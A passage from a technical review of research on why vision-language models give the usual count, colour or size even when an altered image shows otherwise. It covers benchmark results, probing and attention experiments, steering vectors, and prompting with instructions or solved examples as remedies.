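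The effect is small, but blurring is a mild treatment because a sharp leg or feather can still reveal that the subject is a bird. Alzahrani and colleagues chose the settings using one model, and in that model a stronger blur slightly further reduced answers that matched the prior but did not improve accuracy. They didn't remove more of the picture because it might then be unclear whether the parts belonged to one animal or several. The 4.3 points are thus the effect of making the subject somewhat harder to recognise, and the full effect of the prior could be much larger.

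### Larger images

If models miss the extra part because it is too small, larger images should help. Tripling the size of the VLMBias images helped little on average, with gains ranging from almost nothing for Gemini-2.5 Pro to 5.9 points for o4-mini.

The results for o4-mini by subject are more informative. Vo and colleagues report that its accuracy on chess and xiangqi pieces was 53% for the largest images, compared with 44% across all three sizes. The corresponding figures were 13% and 9% for logos, 19% and 15% for flags, and 0% and 0.2% for animals. More pixels seem to help a little when the objects being counted are small, but not with animals' legs, which take up much of the picture.

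Resizing also has limits as a test, because it leaves each part the same share of the picture and can't add detail that the original lacks. It makes it unlikely that the errors on animals come from too few pixels, but a model may still be bad at telling one leg from the next at any size.

### Naming the subject

A name in the question strengthens the expectation without changing how visible the parts are. The two counting studies found different effects. Average accuracy fell by 4.75 points when Vo and colleagues put the name in the question and by 4.49 points when they put it in a strip above the picture. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names with generic words, almost nothing changed.

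Most of the drop in VLMBias came from questions about chess and xiangqi pieces. Averaged over the two models tested, Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini, names in the question lowered accuracy by 17.5 points on these pieces and 6.7 points on flags. Accuracy fell by no more than three points on any other subject. It didn't fall on animals, where it was already 0.09% and had almost no room to fall. That doesn't explain the result in CounterCount, where the models were right about half the time, so their accuracy could have risen or fallen.

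Recognition could explain part of the difference. The CounterCount pictures show familiar subjects clearly, so the word "parrot" adds nothing if a model has already recognised the parrot. But this explanation doesn't fit the chessboards well, because the published neutral question already mentions "chess pieces" and naming the game could hardly have added any information.

Whether a model reasons may matter more. o4-mini lost 28 points on the chess and xiangqi questions with reasoning, while Sonnet 3.7 lost under seven without it. If o4-mini did well by working through the board, the name may have made it more likely to skip that step. Alzahrani and colleagues had turned reasoning off, so their models had no such step to skip. Testing this conjecture would require running both wordings on the same pictures with reasoning on and off.

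Whatever the cause, the chess result is evidence that weak vision is not the complete explanation. With the same pictures, o4-mini answered many of these questions correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, so it must have been able to extract the evidence it needed. The effect of the names in the strip is harder to interpret, because any added text might distract a model. Testing an unrelated word in the strip would have been a useful control.

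Alzahrani and colleagues infer from their result that the knowledge must come from the vision side, not from language alone. A safer reading is that the picture is enough to trigger the expectation. The model may recognise a parrot from the image and still get the number of legs from its language model.

### Larger models

Larger models have learned more about the usual case, but they may also be better at reading images. The net effect of model size differs between the studies. Vo and colleagues compared a small and a large model from each of two families.

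| Model | Correct | Prior answer | Other errors | Flags: correct | Patterned grids: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral, 12 billion parameters | 12.2% | 59.0% | 28.9% | 18.5% | 3.0% |
| Pixtral, 124 billion | 13.6% | 72.3% | 14.1% | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 16.6% | 52.6% | 30.8% | 23.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 13.9% | 67.9% | 18.2% | 11.3% | 20.2% |

Both larger models gave the prior answer more often and made fewer other errors, so their accuracy was about the same as the smaller models'. The last two columns show that with the larger models, accuracy fell by more than half in both families on flags, where the usual number is well known, but rose on the patterned grids, which Vo and colleagues had invented. The larger models seem to have been better at the visual task yet more likely to answer from learned knowledge, a combination that weak vision would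 not produce.

Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite trend in CounterCount. Larger models in the same family were more accurate on altered images and gave fewer answers based on priors, except in the Gemma-3 family, where accuracy fell with size and the bias rate rose. The edits may explain the difference, since better vision helps more when a giraffe has five heads than when a flag has one extra stripe. The CounterCount models are also newer, and two models of different sizes may also differ in their training. VLMBias provides only two such pairs, too few to show that size generally makes models more biased.

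Size affects scores less than other differences between models do. In the test with plain shapes, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters scored 36%, while Llama 3.2 with 11 billion scored 24%.

### People who see the picture briefly

People also fall back on the usual number when they see too little. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people images of animals from VLMBias for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Each person had one viewing time throughout and answered ten multiple-choice questions, five about ordinary animals and five about altered ones. They could take as long as they liked to read each question before seeing the image and to answer it afterwards.

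| Viewing time | People | Ordinary animals: correct | Altered animals: correct | Altered: prior answer | Altered: other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 98.8% | 70.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 second | 28 | 97.9% | 82.9% | 14.3% | 2.9% |
| 2 seconds | 16 | 100% | 93.8% | 5.0% | 1.3% |

After viewing an image for a fifth of a second, people were nearly always right about ordinary animals but only half the time about altered ones, and they gave the usual number for a third of the altered animals. With more time, both kinds of error became rare. This pattern is expected if visual evidence accumulates and gradually outweighs an expectation. It shows that the weak-vision explanation describes a real effect, at least in people.

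The five leading models had no such time limit but were right on only 2% of the altered animals. They behaved like an observer who either saw less than a person sees in 0.2 seconds or gave the evidence much less weight. The human results show that the extra legs are easy to see, so ambiguous pictures can't explain the models' errors, but they don't settle which of the two explanations is right.

The comparison also favours people somewhat. They knew before the picture appeared that they had to look at the legs, and after a few questions they could tell that many of the animals were unusual. The models answered each question without seeing the others. Each viewing time had only 80 to 140 answers about altered animals, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

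### Stable and confident errors

A model that is guessing should sometimes give different answers to the same question. When Vo and colleagues ran VLMBias five times, an average of 92.79% of the answers to a question matched the most common answer to it. They also asked the models afterwards how confident they were. Stated confidence averaged 91.25%, while accuracy averaged 17.89%.

| Model | Correct | At least one of five correct | Agreement between runs | Stated confidence |
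|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 19.5% | 30.2% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.2% | 22.9% | 94.8% | 97.8% |

These figures rule out random guessing as the source of most errors, but they don't show that the models saw the altered part clearly or made no attempt to count. The model in the earlier chessboard example was 95% sure of 32 although its visual evidence favoured 31. Such a model would give the same wrong answer in nearly every run, even if it saw the board poorly.

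Stated confidence is also a doubtful measure of a model's internal state. A language model can learn from text that people are sure how many legs a horse has, and report the same certainty when asked. Comparing each model's confidence with and without the image, or on altered and unaltered images, would be more informative. If confidence dropped on the altered images, the model would have detected some of the conflict between the image and its prior.

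A user can't detect these errors by repeating the question or by asking the model whether it is sure. Taking the most common of several answers won't help much either, because that answer is usually wrong.

### How much each explanation carries

Priors are probably the main cause of errors in counting small numbers of large, clearly visible parts, such as an animal's legs. Larger images didn't help, people could count the legs at a glance, and a small model that could often count plain rectangles almost never counted the legs correctly. These results don't prove that leading models can count legs when they have no expectation about the number. Showing that would require a control with, for example, five unfamiliar objects that match a dog's legs in size, spacing and overlap. The rectangle test was a step in this direction, but it covered only the one small model.

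The best evidence of this kind is still that GPT-4o did better on medical scans when the question didn't name the organs, but that test was about positions rather than counts.

Weak vision and weak counting matter much more for large numbers and small details, such as the lines of a Go board or the badge on a car. A model can't count these reliably even without a prior, so the prior mainly determines which wrong number it gives. Many of these answers would still be wrong without the prior, though in a different way.

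Removing the background from the VLMBias pictures gives a rough estimate of how many errors across the benchmark come from priors rather than an inability to see or count. The five models got 83 of every 100 questions wrong with the original pictures and 62 with the background removed, so about a quarter of the errors disappeared. That share is too high an estimate of the prior's effect to the extent that cropping made counting easier, and too low to the extent that models still recognised the subject. The 35 answers per 100 that still matched the prior could have either cause.

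The two causes also strengthen each other. A model relies more on its prior when its count is uncertain, and a strong prior can outweigh a count that would otherwise have been good enough. For many individual answers, naming only one cause makes little sense.

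## Evidence from inside the models

When a VLM fails to count the fifth leg, the vision encoder may not have registered it, or the information may have reached the language model without affecting the answer. Changing the picture or the question can't show which of these happened. With open models, researchers can also read the internal vectors and change them while the model runs.

### Reading the leg count with a linear probe

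A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. Vo and colleagues probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, which combines a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters with a language model of 500 million. They went through four steps:

1. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and set aside 696 of them for the final test.
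2. They ran each picture through the encoder, whose weights stayed fixed, and averaged the vectors for all the patches into one vector of 1,152 numbers.
3. They fitted a logistic regression on 5,598 of the pictures. This classifier multiplies each of the 1,152 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the animal has five legs. Fitting adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the known leg counts as closely as possible.
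4. They applied the fitted weights to the 696 test pictures.

The classifier can only add up what is already in the vector, so a high score means the encoder's output separates the two kinds of picture in a simple way. The researchers repeated the procedure on the vectors after the projection and in the last layer of the language model. They also ran it on the cropped pictures and plain rectangles from their earlier test of this model.

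| | Animals, whole picture | Animals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projection | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last language layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100% |
| Full model's own answers | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

The probe on the encoder's output was right for 95.26% of the whole pictures. The full model nearly always answered "four" and did no better than chance. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg, but the language model overrides that information with memorised knowledge.

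The decline from 95.26% to 89.08% is weak evidence for their further claim that the language model gradually pulls the vectors towards the memorised answer. The decline amounts to 43 of the 696 test images, and 28 of those are lost in the projection, before the language model runs. The other 15 are lost in the language model, but on the cropped images the probe got 14 more right in the last language layer than after the projection. The leg count therefore remains readable almost to the end of the model.

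### What a probe can miss

The probe may have learned something other than the number of legs. The five-legged animals are edited pictures of normal ones. If the four-legged pictures were not edited, slight traces of the editing would be enough to tell the two groups apart. Cropping to the legs wouldn't help, because the legs are the part that was edited. The probe did even better on plain rectangles, which should have no such traces. But five rectangles may cover more of the picture than four, and an average over all patches could reflect that difference without any counting. A better control would be to edit the four-legged animals too, for instance by redrawing one of their legs.

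The model may also be unable to use information that a probe can read. The probe learned one distinction from thousands of labelled examples, while the model has to answer any question about any picture. They also use different inputs. The probe was given an average over many positions, but the model generates its answer from the vector at the last position. If the leg count stays in the vectors for the image patches and never reaches that position, the probe will find it but the answer won't reflect it.

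For rectangles, the probe on the last language layer classified every test picture correctly, but the model itself was right only 65.52% of the time. Rectangles have no usual number, so this gap of 34 points arose without any learned expectation. The gap for whole animals was not much larger, at 39 points. The type of error is better evidence for a prior, since the model answered "four" almost every time.

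LLaVA-OneVision-S is also a very small model, and a larger language model might make better use of the same encoder. But *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that VLMs overlook their own visual representations, and Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the models already encode the visual information needed.

### Colour in ten models

The most extensive comparison, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026), studied ten open models with up to 72 billion parameters, using 493 pictures of recoloured objects such as a blue banana. If poor vision caused the wrong answers, the internal trace of the altered colour should be weaker when a model answers "yellow" than when it answers "blue".

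They measured that trace by comparing a model's internal vectors for the blue banana with those for an ordinary yellow one. A larger difference means the model has registered the change more strongly. In most of the ten models, the average difference was about the same for right and wrong answers. But in the smaller version of LLaVA-v1.5 it was 20% larger when the model answered correctly, and in the larger version it was 19% smaller. Linear probes could also identify the colour from layers only a tenth of the way through the language model, with nearly the same accuracy for right and wrong answers.

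This is better evidence than the leg probe because it compares right and wrong answers within the same model. Its weakness is that the distance between two vectors reflects every difference between the pictures, not only the colour. The researchers also report that the gap between the two colours' scores in the final layer predicts success far better than the strength of the trace (correlations of 0.85 and 0.20). That is almost true by definition, since the model picks its answer from those scores.

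To test cause and effect, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied internal vectors from a run with the yellow banana into a middle layer of a run with the blue one, a method called activation patching. In 60% to 84% of cases, the answer changed from the altered colour to the usual one. Replacing only the visual tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only the text tokens had almost none. The answer therefore depends on colour information still in the visual tokens at that layer. But inserting the visual tokens of a yellow banana is a lot like showing the model a yellow banana, so the experiment doesn't explain why a model sometimes answers "yellow" when every vector comes from the run with the blue banana.

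In the final layer, the altered colour scored higher than the usual one in 58% to 96% of the pictures, depending on the model, so these models mostly followed the image. Colour also differs from counting because it is visible in any single patch of a banana, while counting legs requires a model to find separate parts in different places and combine them into a number. A model can have information about every leg without working out the total.

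### Attention to the parts being counted

A language model moves information between positions through attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head scores every other position it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix information from those positions into the current one. A visual token with almost no weight at the last position contributes little to the answer directly, but its content may still reach the answer through other tokens.

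Alzahrani and colleagues marked the counted parts in each CounterCount image and measured the attention from the last position to the visual tokens covering those parts. On altered images, the average attention per token was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. This correlation doesn't show that the attention makes the answers correct, because parts that stand out may both attract more attention and be easier to count.

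The researchers therefore raised the attention themselves. They changed the scores as follows, before the model converted them into weights:

new score = old score + log(α), for visual tokens on the counted parts

new score = old score + log(β), for all other visual tokens

The conversion uses the exponential of each score, so adding log(α) multiplies a token's weight by α before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the counted parts have 10% of a head's attention, the rest of the image 30% and the text 60%. With α = 3 and β = 1, the parts' weight rises from 10 to 30 out of a new total of 120, or 25%. With β = 0, the rest of the image gets no attention from that head, and the parts have 30 out of 90, or 33%.

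Alzahrani and colleagues tested α values of 2 and 3 and β values of 0 and 1, applying the change to the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that already picked out the marked parts most reliably. They reported the best of these 12 combinations for each model. Across 14 open models, accuracy on altered images rose by 3.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.0 points.

The researchers conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. This is fair for the answers that changed, because the picture stayed the same. But a gain of 3.3 points is only about 18 more correct answers per model out of 554, so roughly 14 out of 15 errors remained. If too little attention to the parts were the main cause, doubling or tripling it should have corrected far more. Even this small gain is probably overestimated, since the researchers chose the best of 12 settings on the same images they report, and the marked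 regions showed the model where to look. However, they changed at most a tenth of the attention heads and tried only a few settings, so a stronger intervention might achieve more.

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. Vo and colleagues mapped attention in the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B while it answered questions about altered pictures. When shown an Audi badge with five rings, the model attended strongly to all five but answered "4". They show only a few such examples, so it isn't clear how common this is.

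### Hiding the tokens that identify the animal

Wang and colleagues instead removed information. If a model answers "two" because it recognises a peacock, hiding the parts of its internal representation that encode "peacock" should make it more likely to count.

They used two tools, the logit lens and LatentLens, to assign an approximate meaning to each visual token. The logit lens takes a vector from inside a model and applies the model's final step, which converts vectors into scores for words. The researchers classified tokens whose meaning pointed to the usual answer, such as "peacock", as prior cues, and tokens whose meaning pointed to the correct answer, such as "leg", as grounding cues. They counted tokens that fitted both groups as prior cues. They then blocked the prior cues while the model generated its answer. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen visual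 tokens from neither group.

| Task | Gemma-4 31B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +17.9 points | +14.2 points |
| Colour | +9.2 points | +15.0 points |
| Shape | +3.2 points | +6.2 points |

The table shows how blocking the prior cues changed accuracy. Gemma-4's accuracy in counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking prior cues gave higher accuracy than blocking random tokens on every task in both models, so the improvement doesn't come simply from having fewer tokens.

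This is the most direct evidence that recognising the subject causes some of the wrong counts. Unlike blurring and cropping, blocking tokens doesn't change the image or enlarge the legs. It also can't have taught the model to count. It may even have removed some of the legs along with the prior cues, since some of the blocked tokens carried information about both.

The control isn't perfect, because tokens that encode "peacock" probably lie mostly on the bird, while many of the random ones lie in the background. Blocking the bird's body could help just by leaving more of the model's attention for the legs. A stricter control would block the same number of tokens that lie on the animal but don't encode what it is. The test images included both ordinary and altered animals, so the 17.9 points are not a gain on altered images alone. Gemma-4 still got about 41% of the counting questions wrong.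 Some of these errors may come from identity information that remained in other tokens, and some from poor counting.

Wang and colleagues found a similar shift without blocking anything. When they put solved examples in the prompt, the models paid less attention to the prior cues and more to the grounding cues, and accuracy improved.

### Steering answers about colour and size

Other experiments examine how the language model resolves a conflict once both answers are available. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built the set of recoloured objects that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues later used. The set also includes pictures with reversed sizes, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. They tested three models with about seven billion parameters each.

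When shown a blue strawberry and asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models were right 82% to 84% of the time, nearly as often as for unaltered objects. They did worse when asked "What color are most strawberries?", where the correct answer is the usual colour. With the altered picture in view, their accuracy fell from 84–87% to 38–47%. This error is the reverse of the one with five-legged dogs, because the image overrides knowledge that the question asks for.

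The researchers applied the logit lens at each layer to find out when each answer appeared. On the question about most strawberries, the usual colour typically rose first, and the colour in the image overtook it in the middle to late layers. Across the layers, the two answers switched order at least once in 58% of the colour examples for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro.

They then built a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. They showed the model each altered picture with each of the two questions, recorded the vector at the last position, and averaged the difference between the two vectors over all the pictures. Adding this average in a few layers pushes answers towards the image, and subtracting it pushes them towards the prior. The table shows how often steering changed an answer the model originally got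 wrong.

| Model | Colour: to the image | Colour: to the prior | Size: to the image | Size: to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

The success with colour is informative because the steering vector is the same for every picture. It can't contain "blue" for the strawberry and "orange" for the elephant, so the specific colour must come from information the model has already extracted from the image. In about nine out of ten of these cases, the model had the right colour available but answered with the expected one. The result for size is weaker evidence because a question about which of two things is bigger has only two possible answers.

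A similar vector might not correct leg counts, because it reproduces the effect of asking about "this" object instead of "most" objects, and questions about five-legged dogs already refer to the animal in the picture. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also steered a model, using a different method in earlier layers, and improved accuracy by at most 3.8%.

### The heads that settle the conflict

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, traced the choice between image and expectation to individual attention heads. They took odd pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had models complete a matching sentence, "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

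The researchers used the logit lens to pick, from LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 attention heads, the 20 that most favoured the usual word and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the picture. Both groups were concentrated in the last layers. At the final position, the heads that favoured the picture directed 61% of their attention to visual tokens, compared with 29% for the other group. LLaVA-NeXT originally favoured the usual word in 27% of the examples. Strengthening the usual-word heads and weakening the picture heads raised this to 74%, and doing the reverse lowered it to 16%. Gemma 3 responded similarly. Applying the same change to 100 random heads made little difference.

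These heads seem to matter mainly when the picture and the usual answer conflict. Reducing the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image did not affect accuracy on an ordinary test of whether objects are present. Ortu and colleagues also found that attention as a whole tended to favour the image, while the other main component of each layer, the MLP, tended to favour the usual word. An MLP processes each position separately, and earlier research on language models links it to stored facts. The researchers caution that the logit lens gives only an approximate reading of a model's intermediate layers.

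In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) went further by switching off attention heads. They showed five models the recoloured objects and asked what colour each object was "here" or "usually", keeping only the cases in which a model answered both questions correctly. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had much effect on the answers, and most of these were in the second half of the model. When they switched off the heads that promoted the requested answer, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture changed.

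Lietzow and colleagues infer that these models answer from the image by default and need a few specific heads to answer from a prior. If the same heads produce the wrong answer "four", switching them off should make models far better at counting the legs of altered animals. The researchers didn't test this, and it may not work. Their models gave the usual colour because the question asked for it, so the heads may carry out the instruction in the word "usually". The researchers acknowledge that the asymmetry may partly reflect how the models handle the two questions. They found a similar but smaller effect with odd scenes, but the question again determined which answer was wanted, and each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

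Lietzow and colleagues also found that the important attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT shifted from the image to the text when the question was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, the answer changed too, but the important heads kept attending to the image. Low attention to the image therefore can't be a reliable sign in every model that an answer comes from learned expectations.

Golovanevsky and colleagues found that the answer based on the prior emerged before the one based on the image, while Lietzow and colleagues found the reverse with the same set of pictures. The two studies used different methods and different cases. Golovanevsky and colleagues included many examples in which the model eventually answered from the image, while Lietzow and colleagues kept only those in which the model gave the usual colour when asked for it. In both studies, the model's final answer was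 the one that emerged later. The studies agree that this answer forms in the middle and later layers, well after the encoder has processed the image.

### Override or recall

Vo and colleagues think the language model overrides what the encoder detects, while Alzahrani and colleagues argue that recognising the subject leads the model to give the usual number. Both accounts could be true if a model recognises the subject from the image and gets the number from its language model. Hiding the tokens for "peacock" in the masking experiment improved the counts, which supports the idea that the model recognises the subject from the image, but the experiment doesn't show where the model stores the number.

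It is harder to tell whether the model ever works out a count that its expectations could override. With colour, the model often does work out the right answer. The logit lens shows the expected colour competing with the one in the image, and a general push towards the image brings out the right one. With legs, the model may recognise the animal and answer "four" without working out any other number. The probe doesn't settle this, because the vectors can differ between four and five legs without the model having counted them.

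*Counting Circuits* (2026) used activation patching to identify a group of components that VLMs use for counting and, to a large extent, for other visual reasoning tasks. But as Alzahrani and colleagues point out, that work used ordinary images, in which the picture didn't conflict with the usual number. It doesn't show whether the same components are active when the two conflict.

Researchers could test this by applying the logit lens to images of five-legged animals. If "five" scores high in some middle layer and then loses to "four", the model has counted the legs and the prior has overridden the result. If the score for "five" never rises, the model probably hasn't counted them. None of the studies here reports that test for counts. The existing results slightly favor the second possibility, because directing attention to the legs helped much less than hiding the animal's identity did.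 However, the two experiments used different models and pictures, so the comparison is rough.

All of this work also requires access to a model's internal vectors, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't provide. GPT-5 and Gemini make errors that look the same, so the same explanation is plausible for them, but it remains an inference from open models.

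## Reducing the reliance when the model answers

Users of commercial models can change only the instructions, solved examples and images they send, and sometimes whether the model reasons at length or uses tools. They can't amplify attention or hide tokens inside the model.

These methods need testing on ordinary images as well as altered ones. A prompt that merely discourages the usual answer will raise accuracy on images of five-legged dogs and lower it on images of normal dogs.

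### Instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use the image. Vo and colleagues put a sentence before each VLMBias question telling the model not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from what is visible. In a separate test, they asked the model to double-check its answer. The table shows average accuracy over the seven subjects.

| Model | Original question | Told to use only the image | Asked to double-check |
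|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 19.7% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.6% | 19.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| o3 | 18.5% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| o4-mini | 20.3% | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Average | 17.05% | 18.92% | 19.75% |

The instruction raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking the model to double-check its answer raised it by 2.70. Even the larger gain may overstate how well double-checking works. When more than 80% of a model's answers are wrong, anything that makes it change some answers will tend to help, and VLMBias has too few ordinary images to measure how many correct answers the same request would turn into wrong ones.

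More detailed instructions did no better. For the animals, Vo and colleagues told the models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then give the total, but a model can write that it has located four legs without having located any. Accuracy rose from 2.12% to 2.80%, and the models still gave the usual number 93% of the time.

Alzahrani and colleagues used a different kind of instruction in CounterCount. They told the models that some images were digitally altered, so counts might be unrealistic, and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

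This warning tells the model that altered images are common, as well as telling it what to do. In the Bayesian account, that information should lower the prior odds in favour of the usual number. This might explain why the warning raised scores more than the VLMBias instruction did, but the two studies used different models and pictures, and nobody has compared the two wordings on the same set. The warning made little difference to people, who scored 97.5% without it and 97.8% with it.

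Telling a model to rely on the image can also backfire when there is no image. As described earlier, Asadi and colleagues found that a similar instruction made most models more likely to describe pictures they had never received.

### Two solved examples in VLMBias

A prompt can describe the task and also show it through in-context demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the real question. Each example has an image, a question and the correct answer.

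Vo and colleagues tried this on the VLMBias animals with two labelled examples per prompt, a normal animal with four legs and an altered one with five. They varied the species and the order. In a second version, they added to the labels that the leg counts had been verified, and in a third they also included a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs.

| Prompt | o4-mini: correct | o4-mini: usual number | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: usual number |
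|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.18% | 97.25% | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| Two examples | 1.84% | 80.51% | 25.27% | 70.70% |
| Two "verified" examples | 2.57% | 77.94% | 23.81% | 72.53% |
| "Verified" examples and hint | 8.30% | 13.04% | 60.81% | 30.40% |

With two examples, o4-mini's score rose by 1.66 points and GPT-4.1's by 15.75 points. Vo and colleagues found that the reasoning o4-mini writes before answering sometimes included objections to the labels.

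The hint isn't a practical remedy, because a user who knows that the count is unusual has already noticed the problem. With the hint, o4-mini gave the usual number in only 13% of its answers, but only 8% were correct and the other 79% were different wrong numbers. Steering the model away from the usual number was not enough to make it count the legs, at least with this prompt.

GPT-4.1's gains are harder to interpret because some of them may come from copying the answer in the altered example. Of the 91 animals in VLMBias, 68 have five legs, so a model that always copied "five" from that example would score about 75% without counting. The researchers could have checked for this by including animals with other leg counts among the examples and the questions.

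### Sixteen balanced examples

Wang and colleagues designed their study around this problem, using five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, and identifying which way an object faces or where it is relative to another. The main set has 650 ordinary and 510 altered images. An image model drew or redrew both kinds, so the model under test couldn't tell them apart simply by whether they were AI-generated.

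Each prompt contained up to 32 examples from the same task, never including the image in question. The researchers balanced the answers, so for leg counts from one to five, a prompt with 16 examples had three of each number and one more chosen at random. They also mixed ordinary and altered images as evenly as they could. A model therefore gains little by copying the most common answer, and always adding one to the usual number also fails. They tested every question with ten different sets of examples to reduce the influence of any particular set.

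Accuracy should rise about equally on ordinary and altered images if the examples only taught the answer format, but mainly on altered images if they weakened the prior. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when two Qwen3-VL models received 16 examples instead of none.

| Task | 32B: altered | 32B: ordinary | 235B: altered | 235B: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
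| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Relative position | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
| All tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

Almost all of the gains were on the altered images. The 32B model got slightly worse on ordinary images even though its starting score of 86.9% left room for improvement, so high starting scores are not the main reason for the difference.

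The result for direction is less clear than the others. All the altered objects face up or down, and all the ordinary ones face the other four ways, so the examples may simply have shown the model that "up" and "down" were likely answers. Wang and colleagues call this task a test of rare orientations for that reason. They also point out that an 8-billion-parameter model got worse on the altered images even when given the same examples.

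### What the examples change

Balanced examples could help by showing the model that its task is to count, or by showing it that altered animals are common here, which lowers the prior odds of the usual number. Several control tests with Qwen3-VL 32B help to separate these explanations. The figures combine results for ordinary and altered animals.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy in counting legs |
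|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| 16 animals with leg counts | 54.4% |
| 16 pictures of plain shapes with counts | 43.5% |
| 16 animals with colours | 34.6% |
| 16 traffic signs with shapes | 25.2% |
| 16 blank images with leg counts | 28.4% |

Examples with plain shapes produced about half of the full gain, even though they contain no animals and so can't show that odd animals are common. Blank images with the same list of answers produced no gain, so seeing a variety of numbers isn't enough. These results suggest that at least half of the benefit comes from demonstrating counting. The other half could come from that or from showing that odd animals are common, since the animal examples do both.

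The loss of accuracy on ordinary animals is consistent with a weakened prior. A model that counts poorly gets many ordinary animals right only because its expectation of the usual number corrects its miscounts. Wang and colleagues also attribute the loss to unreliable counting. In colour naming, the 32B model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary animals but reached 96.7% on altered ones, which suggests that the examples overcorrected slightly.

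The examples still helped when the prompt included a reminder of the usual fact. Without examples, adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 examples and the reminder, accuracy was still 51.0%.

### Which models benefit

All five model families of around 30 billion parameters improved on average, by between 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL and 30.3 for Qwen3.5. These averages hide large differences in counting. The next table compares counting animals' legs (ordinary and altered combined) with counting plain circles, which have no usual number.

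| Model | Circles: none → 16 examples | Legs: none → 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 54.4% → 83.8% | 42.0% → 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 93.8% → 95.5% | 33.0% → 53.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 95.6% → 94.6% | 30.0% → 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 84.4% → 82.9% | 30.0% → 31.0% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 63.8% → 89.1% | 30.0% → 30.6% |

Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 fit the researchers' explanation well, because they could already count circles and the examples helped only with legs. Gemma-4 improved nearly as much on circles as on legs, so much of its gain may have nothing to do with priors about animals. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 hardly improved on legs, although InternVL3.5 did learn from similar examples with circles.

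Qwen3.5's average gain of 30.3 points also includes a large improvement in judging direction. On plain arrow-like shapes, its accuracy rose from 15.0% to 99.9%. Random guessing among six directions would be right 17% of the time, so the model had probably misunderstood the question at first, and this part of the gain came from learning the task from examples.

Even where demonstrations work, many errors remain. On altered animals alone, they raised accuracy from 4.2% to 35.8% for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 21.3% to 70.1% for Gemma-4 31B. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Wang and colleagues also tested counting from 8 to 16 plain shapes, where expectations about a subject don't interfere. Demonstrations helped with some numbers but not others, and they lowered accuracy for 10 and 15. The researchers conclude that a few demonstrations can bring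 out an ability the model already has but can't reliably strengthen a weak one.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result in VLMBias to too few examples and too little variety in the answers. Two examples labelled "four" and "five" leave it unclear whether the task is to count, to spot edited animals or to choose between two numbers. Sixteen examples that cover every count from one to five are much less ambiguous.

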